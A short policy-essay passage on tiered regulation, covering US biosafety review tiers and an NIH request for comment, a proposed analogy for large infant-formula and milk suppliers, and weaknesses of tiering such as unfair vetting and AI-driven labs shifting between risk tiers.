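American regulators also use tiers. The national review body can finish a case within 30 days if the research responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. *Request for Comment* (2026) from NIH, the main US funder of medical research, proposes safety rules for all biological hazards and fewer administrative requirements for low-risk work. That could give biosafety officers more time for dangerous projects.

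Food rules could follow the same principle. A government might require any company that supplies a large share of a region's infant formula or fresh milk to run manual drills, install independent temperature alarms and limit automatic orders. Corner shops could be exempt. The cost would fall mainly on companies whose products people couldn't easily replace if the company failed.

Tiers have problems too. Vetting is easier for a famous university than for a new company or a laboratory in a poor country, so it can shut out people with good reasons for access. A vetted scientist can lose a password or turn out to be dishonest. Projects can also change tiers. An AI system that chooses the experiments could move from routine to dangerous work overnight, so the laboratory would have to check the tier of each new experiment before the robots ran it.
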